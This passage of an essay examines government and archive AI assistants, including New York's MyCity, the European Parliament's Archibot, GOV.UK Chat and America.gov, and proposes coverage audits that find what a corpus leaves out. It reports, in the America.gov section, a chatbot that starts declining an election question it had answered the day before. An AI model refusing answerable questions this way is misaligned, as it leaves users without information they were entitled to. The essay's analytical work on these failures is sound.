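The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, then examined the whole MyCity website, which had cost more than $100 million. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, covers the chatbot in about two pages. Part of its evidence comes from the city's own review of 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare.

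The auditors also asked their own questions. When they asked where a restaurant could put its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information and that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warned that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

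If an assistant answers a question on the second attempt, the information was probably in the index all along, and the fault lay in the search or in the step that decides which questions to accept, though the model could also have answered from its training. The 23 unanswered questions are harder to interpret because the audit doesn't separate questions whose answers were missing from those whose answers the software failed to find. The city's pages almost certainly explained how to apply for childcare, for example, but they may not have named the mayor.

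The city rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, and much of the dispute was about what total the errors should be measured against. The city argued that the auditors had relied on "isolated examples without proportional context" and that its weekly checks showed over 95 per cent accuracy.

| Measure | City's figure | Comptroller's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% of recorded prompts | 84.8% to 92.7% of questions asked in August 2025 |
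| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of people who gave a rating |

The audit doesn't explain why the number of recorded prompts differed from the number of questions asked, but the difference can change the accuracy rate. For example, if the city counted 95 accurate replies to 100 recorded prompts, but users had asked 112 questions, accuracy would fall from 95 to 84.8 per cent. The city's rate also left out replies that staff had marked as having room for improvement.

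Both feedback figures seem to describe much the same complaints. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Fifty chose thumbs-down, which is 71 per cent of the ratings but only about 2.3 per cent of the questions. The city's figure, the lower one, counts everyone who didn't click as content. The Comptroller's leaves them out, and annoyed users are probably more likely to click, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how many people were dissatisfied.

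The city was right that a few bad examples cannot show how often the chatbot answers badly, and the auditors wrote that their test results could not be generalized to all its answers. But the city's measurements were also doubtful. Its August report recorded no inconsistent answers, whereas the auditors got different answers when they repeated a question. The auditors also recommended that the city deliberately try to make the chatbot fail. The city replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the auditors found the summary too brief to assess.

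The city also claimed "nearly zero hallucinations". According to a footnote in the audit, the city counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or used content from outside the business website and 311. By this definition, a correct answer from a court ruling or a tenants' charity would be a hallucination if neither site contained it. The low rate therefore partly measured how closely the chatbot kept to its corpus.

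Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, without a published account of how many of its failures came from missing pages. Such an account would have been useful to other cities building chatbots.

### Thirty questions for Archibot

The European Parliament tested the models for its archive assistant with 30 questions in French. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, obtained test results through a request for documents and criticised them in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). Its main example is the answer "Robert Schuman 7" to a question about a first president. The ICCL suggests the model had memorised the address of a café in Brussels.

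The ICCL's account is inconsistent about which president the question meant. The ICCL says the model got the first president of the European Commission wrong, but then says the model named Schuman as the first president of the European Parliament. Schuman is the wrong answer for the Commission, whose first president was Walter Hallstein, but a reasonable one for the Parliament. He became the first president of the Parliamentary Assembly in 1958, although Paul-Henri Spaak had led its predecessor from 1952. If the question was about the Parliament, the 7 could be a stray footnote or page number rather than a café. The article quotes the Parliament on its contracts but includes no reply about this answer.

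The ICCL is more convincing when it argues that the Parliament tested very little. One odd answer doesn't show that a system is unreliable. But 30 questions would be too few to establish reliability even if every answer were good, because a system that gets one question in ten wrong still has a 4 per cent chance of answering 30 in a row correctly (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). Asking questions in French also doesn't show whether the assistant finds French documents for someone who asks in Polish or English. The Parliament tested two models, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Titan, and the ICCL found Titan's answers no better.

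The documents also describe the expected users as researchers, archivists and historians, but the Parliament opened the assistant to everyone through its website. A school pupil who read "Robert Schuman 7" might copy it without the check a historian would probably make.

A question about the Parliament's first president is a poor way to find gaps in its archive. The archive is bound to name the Parliament's presidents, so the question tests only the search and the model. A question about what the Parliament's cleaners asked for during a strike would also test whether the archive had kept any record of their demands.

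### An answer key with the same gaps

The Government Digital Service uses six criteria to evaluate GOV.UK Chat. It says staff check factual accuracy by verifying every fact "against GOV.UK sources". For factual completeness, a response must include all the necessary details. DSIT records that the team tests the chatbot on questions paired with an "ideal answer", which it has not published. The program *govuk-chat-evaluation* compares the chatbot's output with the expected output.

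If the ideal answers come from GOV.UK, they lack any fact missing from the site. An expert from the benefits department may know that most appeals about a disability benefit succeed. But if no guidance page includes this fact, the chatbot can leave it out and still get full marks for completeness. A better model or search would not change this score, because the chatbot and its examiners rely on the same website.

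This method has a reasonable defence. Someone who asks when a tax return is due needs the official date, and marking a system correct when it contradicts the tax office would be dangerous. Engineers also need a test of what they can control, and they cannot write missing guidance.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) take this reasoning further in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, arguing that there is "only one source of authoritative truth" for a citizen's question, the government website. That is mostly right for deadlines and fees, but less so for disputes, where a court can overrule the website.

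Their benchmark is the largest public test of such questions. They collected text from 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from it. They used posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, to make the questions sound natural, and gave each question an invented asker with an age group, income level and part of the UK. Because the subject of every question came from the GOV.UK text, the benchmark has no questions about problems that the pages don't mention.

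The researchers tested 11 models without giving them any documents. Software split each reply into separate claims, and a small language model checked them against the expected answer. The score combines

precision = supported claims / all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims / facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

into F1, using the formula given earlier for the Dutch wills. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average in the main test, 0.87. No model declined to answer more than 1.4 per cent of the questions when it had no sample answers to imitate.

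This formula can penalise a reply for including true facts that aren't on GOV.UK. Suppose the expected answer about a pension has six facts. A reply that gives only those six facts scores 1. If a second reply adds two true facts from an ombudsman's report, which the expected answer doesn't support, its precision falls to 6/8 and its score to 0.86, although the user has learned more.

The formula can also give high recall to an incomplete reply. It counts supported claims, so six versions of the same fact could count as six. Replies were often much longer than the expected answers, with Claude 4.5 Haiku making almost 17 more claims on average. Majithia and colleagues had people check samples of the scoring, and their judgments mostly agreed with the software's. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a reply contained every fact in the expected answer, let alone a fact that GOV.UK lacks.

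### Nine facts out of fifteen

Three measurements are easy to confuse, and only the last one can reveal a gap in the corpus.

groundedness = claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the answer

recall against the corpus = relevant facts in the corpus that the answer includes / all relevant facts in the corpus

coverage = facts on an outside list that the corpus contains / all facts on that list

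Groundedness falls when a model makes things up, and recall falls when the search or the model misses something in the corpus. Coverage is the share of relevant cases that the corpus contains, so it doesn't depend on the model. To measure it, somebody has to compile a list of those cases from other sources. The official count of deaths caused by American police, for example, covered about 44 per cent of the deaths estimated in *The Lancet*.

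The invented care home Hillside shows how the three can differ. Suppose people outside the inspection agency list 15 facts about what happened there in 2019. Nine are in the agency's documents, including the number of complaints and the inspection result. The other six appear only in an ombudsman's report and relatives' letters. Two of these are that nobody answered the call bells at night and that one resident lay on the floor for hours after a fall. When a user asks what happened at Hillside, the assistant makes nine claims, one for each fact in its corpus.

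Groundedness is 9/9 and recall against the corpus is 9/9, so the assistant has two perfect scores. Coverage is 9/15, or 60 per cent. If every relevant fact in the corpus is also on the outside list, the share of the list that reaches the user is

recall against the corpus × coverage = 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

If the agency then adds the ombudsman's report and the letters, the assistant has more to search and gives 12 of the 15 facts.

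| Measure | Agency's documents only | With the report and letters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the answer | 9 | 12 |
| Groundedness | 100% | 100% |
| Recall against the corpus | 100% | 80% |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Share of the 15 facts in the answer | 60% | 80% |

The user learns more, but recall against the corpus drops from 100 to 80 per cent. A manager who saw only the first two scores might conclude that the new documents had made the assistant worse and remove them. The count also treats all facts as equally important, though most people would rather know about the fall than the date of the inspection. Auditors could give serious facts more weight, provided they set the weights before seeing any answers.

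### How to test coverage

A coverage audit should begin with sources the agency didn't write. Ombudsman reports and court findings contain facts already investigated. Advice charities know what people ask when the official page hasn't helped, and oral histories can describe events that no office recorded. The auditors should draw cases at random from each source. If they pick famous scandals, the assistant may do unusually well because ministers have since published apologies and guidance about them.

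They then write each question as the person might have asked it at the time. A woman born in the 1950s would have asked why nobody told her that her pension age was rising, not what the ombudsman found about the department's communications. Two people should list the relevant facts separately before either looks at the corpus, then settle their differences. They should label a court's finding differently from a witness's memory. For an oral history, the fact may be that three former workers described a beating, even if nobody can prove the beating happened.

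To measure coverage, the auditors look for each fact in the whole corpus. They shouldn't rely on the assistant's own search, because it might miss a passage that is there. About 370 facts would be enough to estimate coverage near 60 per cent to within 5 points, if the facts were independent. Facts from the same report tend to be present or missing together, so a real audit would need more.

Auditors should also take a matching sample from official sources, such as a department's annual report. Overall coverage of 65 per cent could mean that the corpus contains 65 per cent of what each side reported, or that it favours the department, with 90 per cent of what the department reported and 40 per cent of what claimants reported.

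Next, the auditors run every question under three conditions, with the same model and instructions:

1. with the assistant's normal index;
2. with a private copy of the index to which they have added the outside sources;
3. with the relevant passage placed directly in the model's prompt.

If a fact appears only in the third condition, the search failed to find it. If it appears in the second but not the first, the normal index probably lacked it, which the earlier search of the corpus can confirm. If it is missing even from the third, the model left it out of its answer. New York's experience suggests asking each question several times and in more than one wording. The auditors should also count facts that the assistant gave in the first condition but left out in the second, since extra documents can push useful passages out of the few the model receives.

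This comparison shows whether a fact was missing from the index but not why. To learn why, someone has to trace the fact back through the stages at which records disappear.

| Where the fact was lost | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Never recorded | Witnesses describe the event, but no register or list mentions a file |
| Destroyed | A disposal list includes the file |
| Kept secret | A withdrawal sheet or a refused request confirms that the file exists |
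| Not digitised or described | The fact is in a paper file that the catalogue describes only vaguely |
| Left out of the index | The text is online, but a search of the index for its exact words finds nothing |
| Not retrieved | The passage is in the index but not among those the model received |
| Omitted by the model | The model received the passage but didn't use the fact |

Some facts will fit two rows. The first two rows will often be hard to tell apart, because offices also lose disposal lists. Even a rough count would help managers decide whether to spend money on engineers or on scanning and cataloguing.

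An assistant's developers should not see all the questions in a coverage audit, because they could add the missing pages for those questions and leave the rest of the corpus as it was. Majithia and colleagues keep one of their four datasets private, and a coverage audit could keep some of its questions private too.

### Objections to an outside list

Low coverage is not always a fault. An assistant that explains how to renew a passport doesn't need the history of the passport office, and a department could fairly object that its chatbot was never supposed to know what an ombudsman found. The auditors should therefore report results by type of question and let the agency declare some types out of scope. The agency would have to publish those exclusions so users could see, for example, that the assistant covers how to appeal but not how often appeals succeed.

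A more serious problem is that outside sources also have gaps. To take a case to an ombudsman, someone has to know that one exists, complain to the department first, and then keep going for months or years. People who gave up after the first refusal are missing from the ombudsman's reports as well as from the official guidance. Advice charities see more of them, but only those who find an adviser. A corpus could therefore cover most of the outside list and still miss the people with the fewest records.

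Statisticians have a partial remedy, which ecologists use to count fish. Suppose an ombudsman's reports on a scandal contain 40 relevant facts, interviews with the people affected contain 30, and 12 are in both. If the two sources found their facts independently, the interviews show that the reports caught about 12 in 30, or 40 per cent, of all the facts. The estimated total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

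The two sources together list only 58, so about 42 would be missing from both. But the sources are seldom independent. A dramatic event is likely to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The calculation is still a useful warning against treating any list as complete.

The work would once have been too expensive for most agencies, because people had to read every report and search thousands of pages for each fact. Current language models can do most of the first reading, with people checking the results. But the models could repeat an agency's assumptions about which facts matter, so people who know the subject from outside the agency, such as welfare advisers, should do some of the checking.

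### The nearest existing tests

Some recent tests include parts of this design. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading AI chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff compared the replies with the charity's own benchmark answers. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's report, found many accurate answers. But some chatbots gave out-of-date information, and several presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

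A coverage audit needs daily repetition and an answer key from outside the developer. Full Fact's test had both, but it covered consumer chatbots, which can draw on much more than government pages. Anyone could put its 22 questions to GOV.UK Chat, but they are too few to map the gaps in a corpus.

Indiana also repeated its questions, but to compare AI models. Before launching its Ask Indiana chatbot, the state put the same 50 questions to one model after another, scored the answers against a rubric and reused the questions at each model upgrade, according to StateTech (2026). This is a sensible way to choose a model, but a gap in the state's content would be much harder to find this way, because it would affect every model.

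America.gov shows why auditors must test the answers as well as the corpus. On the day it opened in September 2026, users asked the chatbot whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election. It answered that official assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome, which contradicted President Trump. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the chatbot's first-day answers were generally based on government records, even when these contradicted the administration. The day after it opened, the chatbot responded to the same question by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

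The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether officials changed the chatbot's settings. The chatbot continued to contradict Trump about inflation. If the election records were still in its index, its coverage was the same on both days, but users could no longer learn from it what the records contained. An auditor who tested it only on the first day would have reported a result that was out of date within 24 hours.

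No published audit appears to have compared a government assistant's corpus with an outside list of facts, run the assistant with and without those sources, or traced its omissions to their causes. Outsiders could already do part of this for GOV.UK Chat, which drew on about 80,000 pages of guidance by May 2026, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). They could put questions from an advice charity to the chatbot and search the public website for whatever the answers left out. But only the government can see which passages the chatbot's search returned, so outsiders could often show that an answer was incomplete but not why.

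Staff assistants are harder to examine because the public can neither use them nor read all the documents they search. One way to study them is through records requests, which researchers used to build *GovChat*, a collection of 3,216 conversations between officials and chatbots from 15 state and local jurisdictions in five American states. About a fifth of the conversations concerned policy analysis, where omitting a complaint or an old objection could affect a decision. The logs contain officials' questions and the chatbots' answers, but to find out what the answers left out, researchers would also need the underlying documents or people who remember what happened.

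## Telling users what is missing and adding other records

The European Parliament calls its archive assistant "Ask the EP Archives", and its website announced that the historical archives "now speak directly to citizens". Critics of this language argue that it makes a partial collection look complete. The user sees a short, confident reply with references, but none of the choices that shaped it, such as what officials recorded and what the search returned. When the assistant launched, one LinkedIn user wrote that this part of history was finally available in a way that was "not filtered, not opinionated".

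The critics also think such wording encourages the wrong kind of question. An assistant can be very good at finding documents that share a theme but no keywords. But the Parliament has also suggested questions such as "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" A historian would answer that by comparing sources and asking who wrote them and why, whereas the assistant summarises whichever documents rank highest.

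People misread archives long before AI. Many readers took official files at face value, and most of the public never had a precise idea of what an archive is, so there was little understanding for a chatbot to disrupt. The critics accept that the misunderstandings are old but reply that assistants make them worse, because users no longer see the historian's intermediate steps and because the systems make more mistakes than an expert would. Mistakes will become less of a concern as models improve, but the hidden steps will remain a problem because a better model will write a more convincing account from the same few documents.

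The critics want providers to state at the outset how many documents an assistant can search, what kind they are, and how many it uses for each reply. Archibot has reportedly used ten at most. The critics would also call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. The term is accurate, but a school pupil may not know what it means, so a label such as "summary of six documents" would be plainer.

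### Do people heed warnings?

Most assistants already have a disclaimer, but there is only weak evidence that disclaimers change what people do. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes how the team struggled to make users understand even a simple warning. The team first put it on the start page and then gave it its own page, but neither worked well enough. Some users believed that an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, or that answers from GOV.UK could not be wrong at all.

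The team then switched to timed messages inside the chat, which users could answer with "I understand" or "tell me more". In testing, just under 80 per cent of participants understood that answers could contain inaccurate information. This was much higher than before, although earlier tests had asked the question differently. A product manager explained in a comment on the Government Digital Service blog that, by 2026, the team had cut the app's introduction to three messages, covering the chatbot's purpose and scope, double-checking answers, and the use of conversation data.

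About one participant in five therefore still did not understand that an answer might be wrong. It is harder to explain that an accurate answer may leave something out. Users appreciated the links under each answer, but these are little help with omissions because they lead to the pages the answer came from. A user who follows them may find the same facts and the same gap.

In the survey behind *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents gave low marks to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred warnings that told them what to do, such as "double-check for accuracy". But people may not act on the warnings they prefer, and *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

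*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment that measured the behaviour of 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before they edited a paragraph that AI had written for them, and again before they chose between versions. Some of the warnings were quite specific, for example that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. Even though writers could not skip the warnings, none had a reliable effect on how often people edited the text, which was 23.1 per cent without a warning, or on how often they preferred it to their own. The writers may simply have liked the AI's version, and polishing a paragraph is a different task from looking up a fact.

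Warnings about particular kinds of case may work better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail could help people catch its errors. A notice about a gap in the records might work similarly. For example, "These records contain almost nothing written by workers" gives a reader a reason to doubt an answer about workers, but not one about ships. No one appears to have published a test of such a notice on a government assistant.

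### A list of what was left out

Someone has to know what is missing before anyone can write such a notice. Jo and Gebru proposed in *Lessons from Archives* (2019) that machine-learning researchers borrow archivists' methods for recording their choices. Researchers often trained models on whatever text was easiest to get. Jo and Gebru counted at least 21 papers from one 2019 conference with titles showing that they used Twitter, other social media or online news.

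An archive with a mission statement first commits to collecting material on certain subjects or groups, and its staff then look for that material even if it is hard to find. Archivists also record what they add and what they exclude, and more than one person reviews the choices. These procedures let later critics see who made a choice and why, but they don't guarantee fairness. Jo and Gebru point out that traditional archives mainly preserved the papers of the elite until the 1960s.

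Jo and Gebru were writing mainly about training data. Their proposal suits a RAG assistant even better, because developers can list, add or remove each document in an index separately. The official record of GOV.UK Chat, with its "N/A" in the field for completeness, is a long way from this. For the invented dockyard's archive assistant, a public statement might read like this:

> This assistant searches 48,000 pages of dockyard records from 1920 to 1970. Managers and clerks wrote nearly all of them. An event may have happened even if a search finds nothing about it. The archivist last checked the list below on 1 November 2026.

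| Left out | Years | Who is missing as a result | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of complaint | 1920–1945 | Quay workers and their families | Pulped to save space | County archivist, 1971 |
| Accident books | 1946–1958 | Injured workers | Handwritten and not yet scanned | Digitisation board, 2024 |
| Disciplinary files | 1950–1970 | Workers accused of misconduct | Closed to protect living people | Access panel, 2025 |
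| 2,300 faint carbon copies | 1939–1945 | Mostly women in wartime jobs | Text failed a quality check | Software team, 2026 |
| Union branch minutes | 1920–1970 | Union members | The archive never asked for them | Nobody |

The last entry is probably the most useful, because someone could fix the gap it describes with a phone call. A coverage audit would find more gaps like it. The list can't include events that nobody wrote down or files whose existence is secret. Entries also need careful wording, since one about a single disciplinary file could identify the person in it.

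Few users will open such a page, so developers could store each entry with its dates and subjects and have ordinary code attach it to any answer about the same years and people. Someone who asked about a walkout in 1931 would then learn that an archivist had pulped the workers' letters. Adding the entries to the index would be less reliable, because each would have to outrank thousands of other chunks to reach the model.

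### INDRA and the model's own beliefs

A list of gaps describes the whole corpus, but a user may also want to know where a particular claim came from. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a research tool built for this. The tool searches corporate archives, mostly papers that tobacco, chemical and other companies had to hand over in lawsuits, but its safeguards could also work on government files. Each analysis has five steps.

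1. The researcher searches several archives at once and chooses which documents to analyse. The limit is 500,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, or roughly five scholarly books.
2. Software gives the model the text of those documents and blocks access to the web.
3. The model writes a reply under thirty instructions. It has to cite a document for every factual claim and report which documents contain no evidence for it.
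4. Tags mark sentences that go beyond the documents. One tag means that a claim comes from the model's training, and another that it is an interpretation.
5. A script that contains no language model compares each quotation with the source text and removes fabricated ones before the user sees the reply. It also tags claims that it can't find in the documents, so the labels don't depend on the model's own account of where it got something.

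For example, if none of the chosen documents identifies Rosa Parks and a user asks who she is, the tool should reply that the documents don't answer the question. The tool also lists the documents it excluded from an analysis, with the reason for each. This is close to what Jo and Gebru wanted datasets to gain from archivists' methods.

Akselrad and Proctor compared INDRA with an unmodified model, Claude Sonnet 5, using the same documents. None of INDRA's 3,643 quotations was fabricated, while the unmodified model fabricated a handful. The unmodified model also credited real quotations to the wrong document 5.1 per cent of the time with a light load of documents and 9.2 per cent with a heavy one, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 per cent for INDRA. These are good results, but the developers ran the test themselves, and INDRA should produce very few fabricated quotations because a script deletes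 them.

An assistant can quote a memo accurately even when the memo is dishonest. Akselrad and Proctor call this the gullibility problem. In one session, the model was given extracts from more than a hundred issues of Exxon's employee magazines and concluded that the company regarded climate as "an actively debated but taken-seriously physical phenomenon". Historians have shown that Exxon was campaigning against the scientific consensus by then. Companies learned to write memos with future lawsuits in mind, and officials may write more carefully when they expect a freedom of information request. Users can therefore tell from INDRA's tags whether a statement comes from the documents or from the model, but not whether it is true or just something its writer wanted later readers to believe.

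INDRA's word search may be more useful for finding what records leave out. It lists every use of a word or phrase with the surrounding text, without using a language model. In a collection of about 1,800 fossil fuel company magazines, the phrase "climate science" never appears. A historian could search the dockyard's board minutes for "strike" in the same way, and a count of zero would be a finding about the minutes. But scanning errors can cause the search to miss a word, and the count applies only to the documents searched. Exxon's scientists were modelling global warming by the early 1980s, so ignorance does not explain why the phrase is missing from its staff magazines.

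### TRACE and the search for sources

With INDRA, the researcher chooses the documents. In *TRACE*, Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026) let a model do most of the searching but make it account for its choices. Their tool returns a ranked list of sources instead of an essay. They tested it on 3,386 French documents from 1887, taken from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers with different political views.

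Suppose a historian asks how deputies and the press reacted to that year's scandal over the sale of honours by the president's son-in-law. A planning step splits the question into parts, one for the debates and one for each newspaper. Software combines searches by keyword, meaning and date for each part. The model then reads the passages in batches and accepts each one with a reason of up to 120 characters, rejects it, or holds it for later.

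A rejection applies only to that passage, so a later page of the same debate can still come up. When the searching ends, the model reviews the passages it had put on hold, using everything it has found since. It then writes a briefing for the next part of the question, and the plan can change if the briefing reveals a gap. Documents accepted in several parts of the search go to the top of the final list. For each one, the historian can see which part of the question led to it, which search found it and why the model accepted it.

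Limiting the number of results within each collection, rather than across all of them, matters especially for people with few records. Bian and colleagues do this because they found that a single limit tended to cut out documents from the smaller collections. If the invented care agency reserved two of the model's five places for complaint letters, the model would receive two every time, instead of having a 4.9 per cent chance of receiving even one. Some questions would then bring in irrelevant letters, but a model can ignore those more easily than it can infer what a missing letter says.

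Across 1,752 questions, TRACE placed an average of 86 per cent of the correct documents among its first ten results, compared with 73 per cent for search by meaning alone and 64 per cent for keyword search. The difference was greatest for questions that compared viewpoints across sources, where TRACE found 67 per cent and search by meaning found 30 per cent. TRACE costs about two US cents a question, which even a small archive could afford.

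Bian and colleagues also worked out what had gone wrong with each document that TRACE missed:

| What happened to the missed document | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| The model saw it and judged it irrelevant | 36.8% |
| No search found it | 36.5% |
| The model accepted it but ranked it below tenth | 17.4% |
| The model held it and never accepted it | 9.3% |

The tool's most common error was thus to wrongly reject a document, but Bian and colleagues describe recorded reasons only for acceptances. A historian may therefore not learn why a document is missing from the list. A short reason for each rejection would make many of the tool's errors easier to catch. Bian and colleagues plan to let experts inspect held documents before the tool discards them.

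Twenty-four researchers have had access to the tool since March 2026, but nobody has measured whether the recorded reasons help them or save them any checking. The test also covers only one year, and every correct document was in the collection from the start. A Paris laundress whom neither newspaper interviewed in 1887 is therefore missing from both the questions and the answers.

### Accounts from outside the state

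To include people like her, an archive has to look beyond official papers and the press. Community archives are collections that people assemble about their own lives, often without a government or university involved. One American example is *A People's Archive of Police Violence in Cleveland*, which two of its founders describe in detail in *Power to the People* (Williams and Drake, 2017).

In May 2015, a judge acquitted a Cleveland police officer who had fired 49 shots through the windscreen of a car in which two people died. Archivists from across the country were due to meet in the city that August, and some offered to help local campaigners. The campaigners had already filmed hours of testimony about the police but had no way to publish such large files. The archivists built a website for the videos, then spent two days recording oral histories at places such as social service centres,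 recreation centres and a public library.

The archivists approached nearly 200 people and collected accounts from 45. About three-quarters declined to be interviewed. Some feared reprisals from the police, some had lawsuits under way, and others thought that talking would change nothing. A few suspected the archivists of working with the police. A community archive therefore has gaps too, and the accounts it lacks may be mostly from the people with the most to fear.

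The accounts that people did give contain details an arrest record might well leave out, even if it gave the correct time and charge. LaShawnna Riley said that after a dispute with her fiancé, officers would not let her get dressed and took her to jail in her underwear.

Consent is the first difficulty in giving such accounts to a government assistant. People who agreed to appear on a campaigners' website did not agree to let a state-run chatbot answer from their accounts. Their consent would be especially wrong to assume in a project where some people had refused to take part because they suspected police involvement. The assistant's operator would need to ask contributors again, and to delete the chunks taken from the account of anyone who later withdrew.

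Contributors also face risks. The Cleveland team feared defamation suits, retaliation and subpoenas, so it collected as little information about contributors as it could. It had studied the Boston College case, in which researchers recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland on the understanding that the interviews would stay sealed until the interviewees died. Police investigating a 1972 murder later obtained some of the tapes through the American courts. An assistant adds another risk because it can combine details from several anonymous accounts that nobody would have connected by hand.

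Linking to outside records often avoids much of this. If someone asks about complaints against the Cleveland police, an official assistant could describe the community archive in a sentence and link to it without copying anything. The archive would keep control of its material and could take an account down at any time. Fewer people would read the accounts, since many won't follow the link.

Anonymous accounts are also harder to check. Williams and Drake answer that police records contain falsehoods too. They cite the 2015 death of Walter Scott in South Carolina. An officer reported that Scott had tried to grab his Taser, but a bystander's video showed Scott running away before the officer shot him in the back. This is a good reason not to assume that official files are true, but it doesn't make unsupported accusations true, so an assistant should attribute both kinds of statement to whoever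 made them. The accounts of 45 volunteers also can't show how common police violence is, and an assistant that summarized them as "Cleveland residents say" would go far beyond what the archive supports.

Ombudsman reports raise fewer of these problems, because investigators have heard both sides and published the result. But an ombudsman's finding does not guarantee compensation. In December 2024, ministers accepted the ombudsman's finding about women's state pensions and apologised, but refused to pay the recommended compensation. An assistant that had indexed the report but not the ministers' reply could have led a woman to expect money that the government had already refused to pay.

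### A benefits office and an archive

How much outside accounts should shape an answer depends on what the person will do with it. Suppose a woman asks a benefits assistant whether she needs to send a medical report with her claim. The guidance says she does, but three people on a charity's website recall succeeding without one. If the assistant blended these sources, it might tell her that a report is often unnecessary, and she could lose her claim. She needs the rule that the office will apply. The other claimants' experiences may still help her, for instance by warning her that the office tends to lose reports sent by post, but they belong in a separate, clearly labelled part of the answer.

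A historian who asks an archive assistant how the same office treated claimants in 1985 needs more than the rulebook, which shows only how staff were supposed to behave. Claimants' letters and oral histories are central evidence for this question, and an answer without them would be incomplete.

| Outside record | Benefits assistant | Archive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Binding tribunal ruling | Put it with the rule, and above guidance it overrides | Search it with the official files |
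| Ombudsman's finding | Include it where it affects a claim or complaint, with the government's reply | Search it with the official files |
| Claimant's own account | Keep it apart from the rule, or link to it | Search it with the official files, and name the kind of source |
| Anonymous accusation against a named person | Leave it out | Include it only with consent and legal advice |

Searching each kind of record separately would make this much easier. If rules and experiences are in one index, a single ranking determines which of them the model reads, and a personal story in everyday words may well outrank the regulation. With separate indexes, the benefits assistant can always retrieve the rule first, and the archive assistant can always include some records from outside the state.

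### Gaps that should stay

Some records should stay out of an assistant, however useful they might be. For more than a century, officials, missionaries and anthropologists recorded the ceremonies, songs and family histories of Indigenous peoples, often without permission, and public institutions still hold many of these records. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their communities, lands and knowledge, including data that others collected.

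In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles, which apply this idea to the handling of data:

- Collective benefit: the community the data concerns should gain from its use.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should decide who may use the data and how.
- Responsibility: people who use the data should be able to show how they support the community.
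- Ethics: the community's own view of harm and benefit should guide decisions throughout.

The alliance intended them to complement the 2016 FAIR principles, which call for research data to be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable across different systems) and reusable. An archive assistant makes records much easier to find, so it could reveal a song meant only for initiated men to anyone who typed in its subject.

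Software to prevent this already exists. Jo and Gebru mention Mukurtu, a platform that grew out of work with the Warumungu people of central Australia and lets a community decide who may see each item, for instance only women or only certain families. An assistant could apply the same rules by filtering chunks before the search, as staff assistants can with restricted documents. A community might also ask that the assistant not mention a withheld item, because even the name of a ceremony can be sensitive. In that case, a public list of gaps should leave the item out or describe it only in general terms.

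Respecting such a decision can deprive historians of a great deal of evidence. About 38,000 people filed claims under a Canadian process that compensated former pupils of the country's residential schools for abuse, and many described the abuse in confidential hearings. The federal government argued that it should control what happened to the records. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a plan to destroy them after 15 years unless the claimant chose to have them preserved. They are due to be destroyed in September 2027. An assistant that answers questions about the schools will never have most of this testimony, though it could draw on accounts that survivors gave to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. It should explain that survivors had the right to decide whether their records were kept, so that nobody takes the missing files as evidence that little abuse happened.

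A community can also use its authority to control records to open them. The Passamaquoddy people of Maine worked with the Library of Congress on wax cylinder recordings that an anthropologist had made of their songs and stories in 1890, and the library put some of them online with the community's own labels and explanations. Families looking for a child who was sent to a boarding school usually want more access to the state's files. A ministry therefore can't use the principles to justify hiding its own letters about how it ran those schools.
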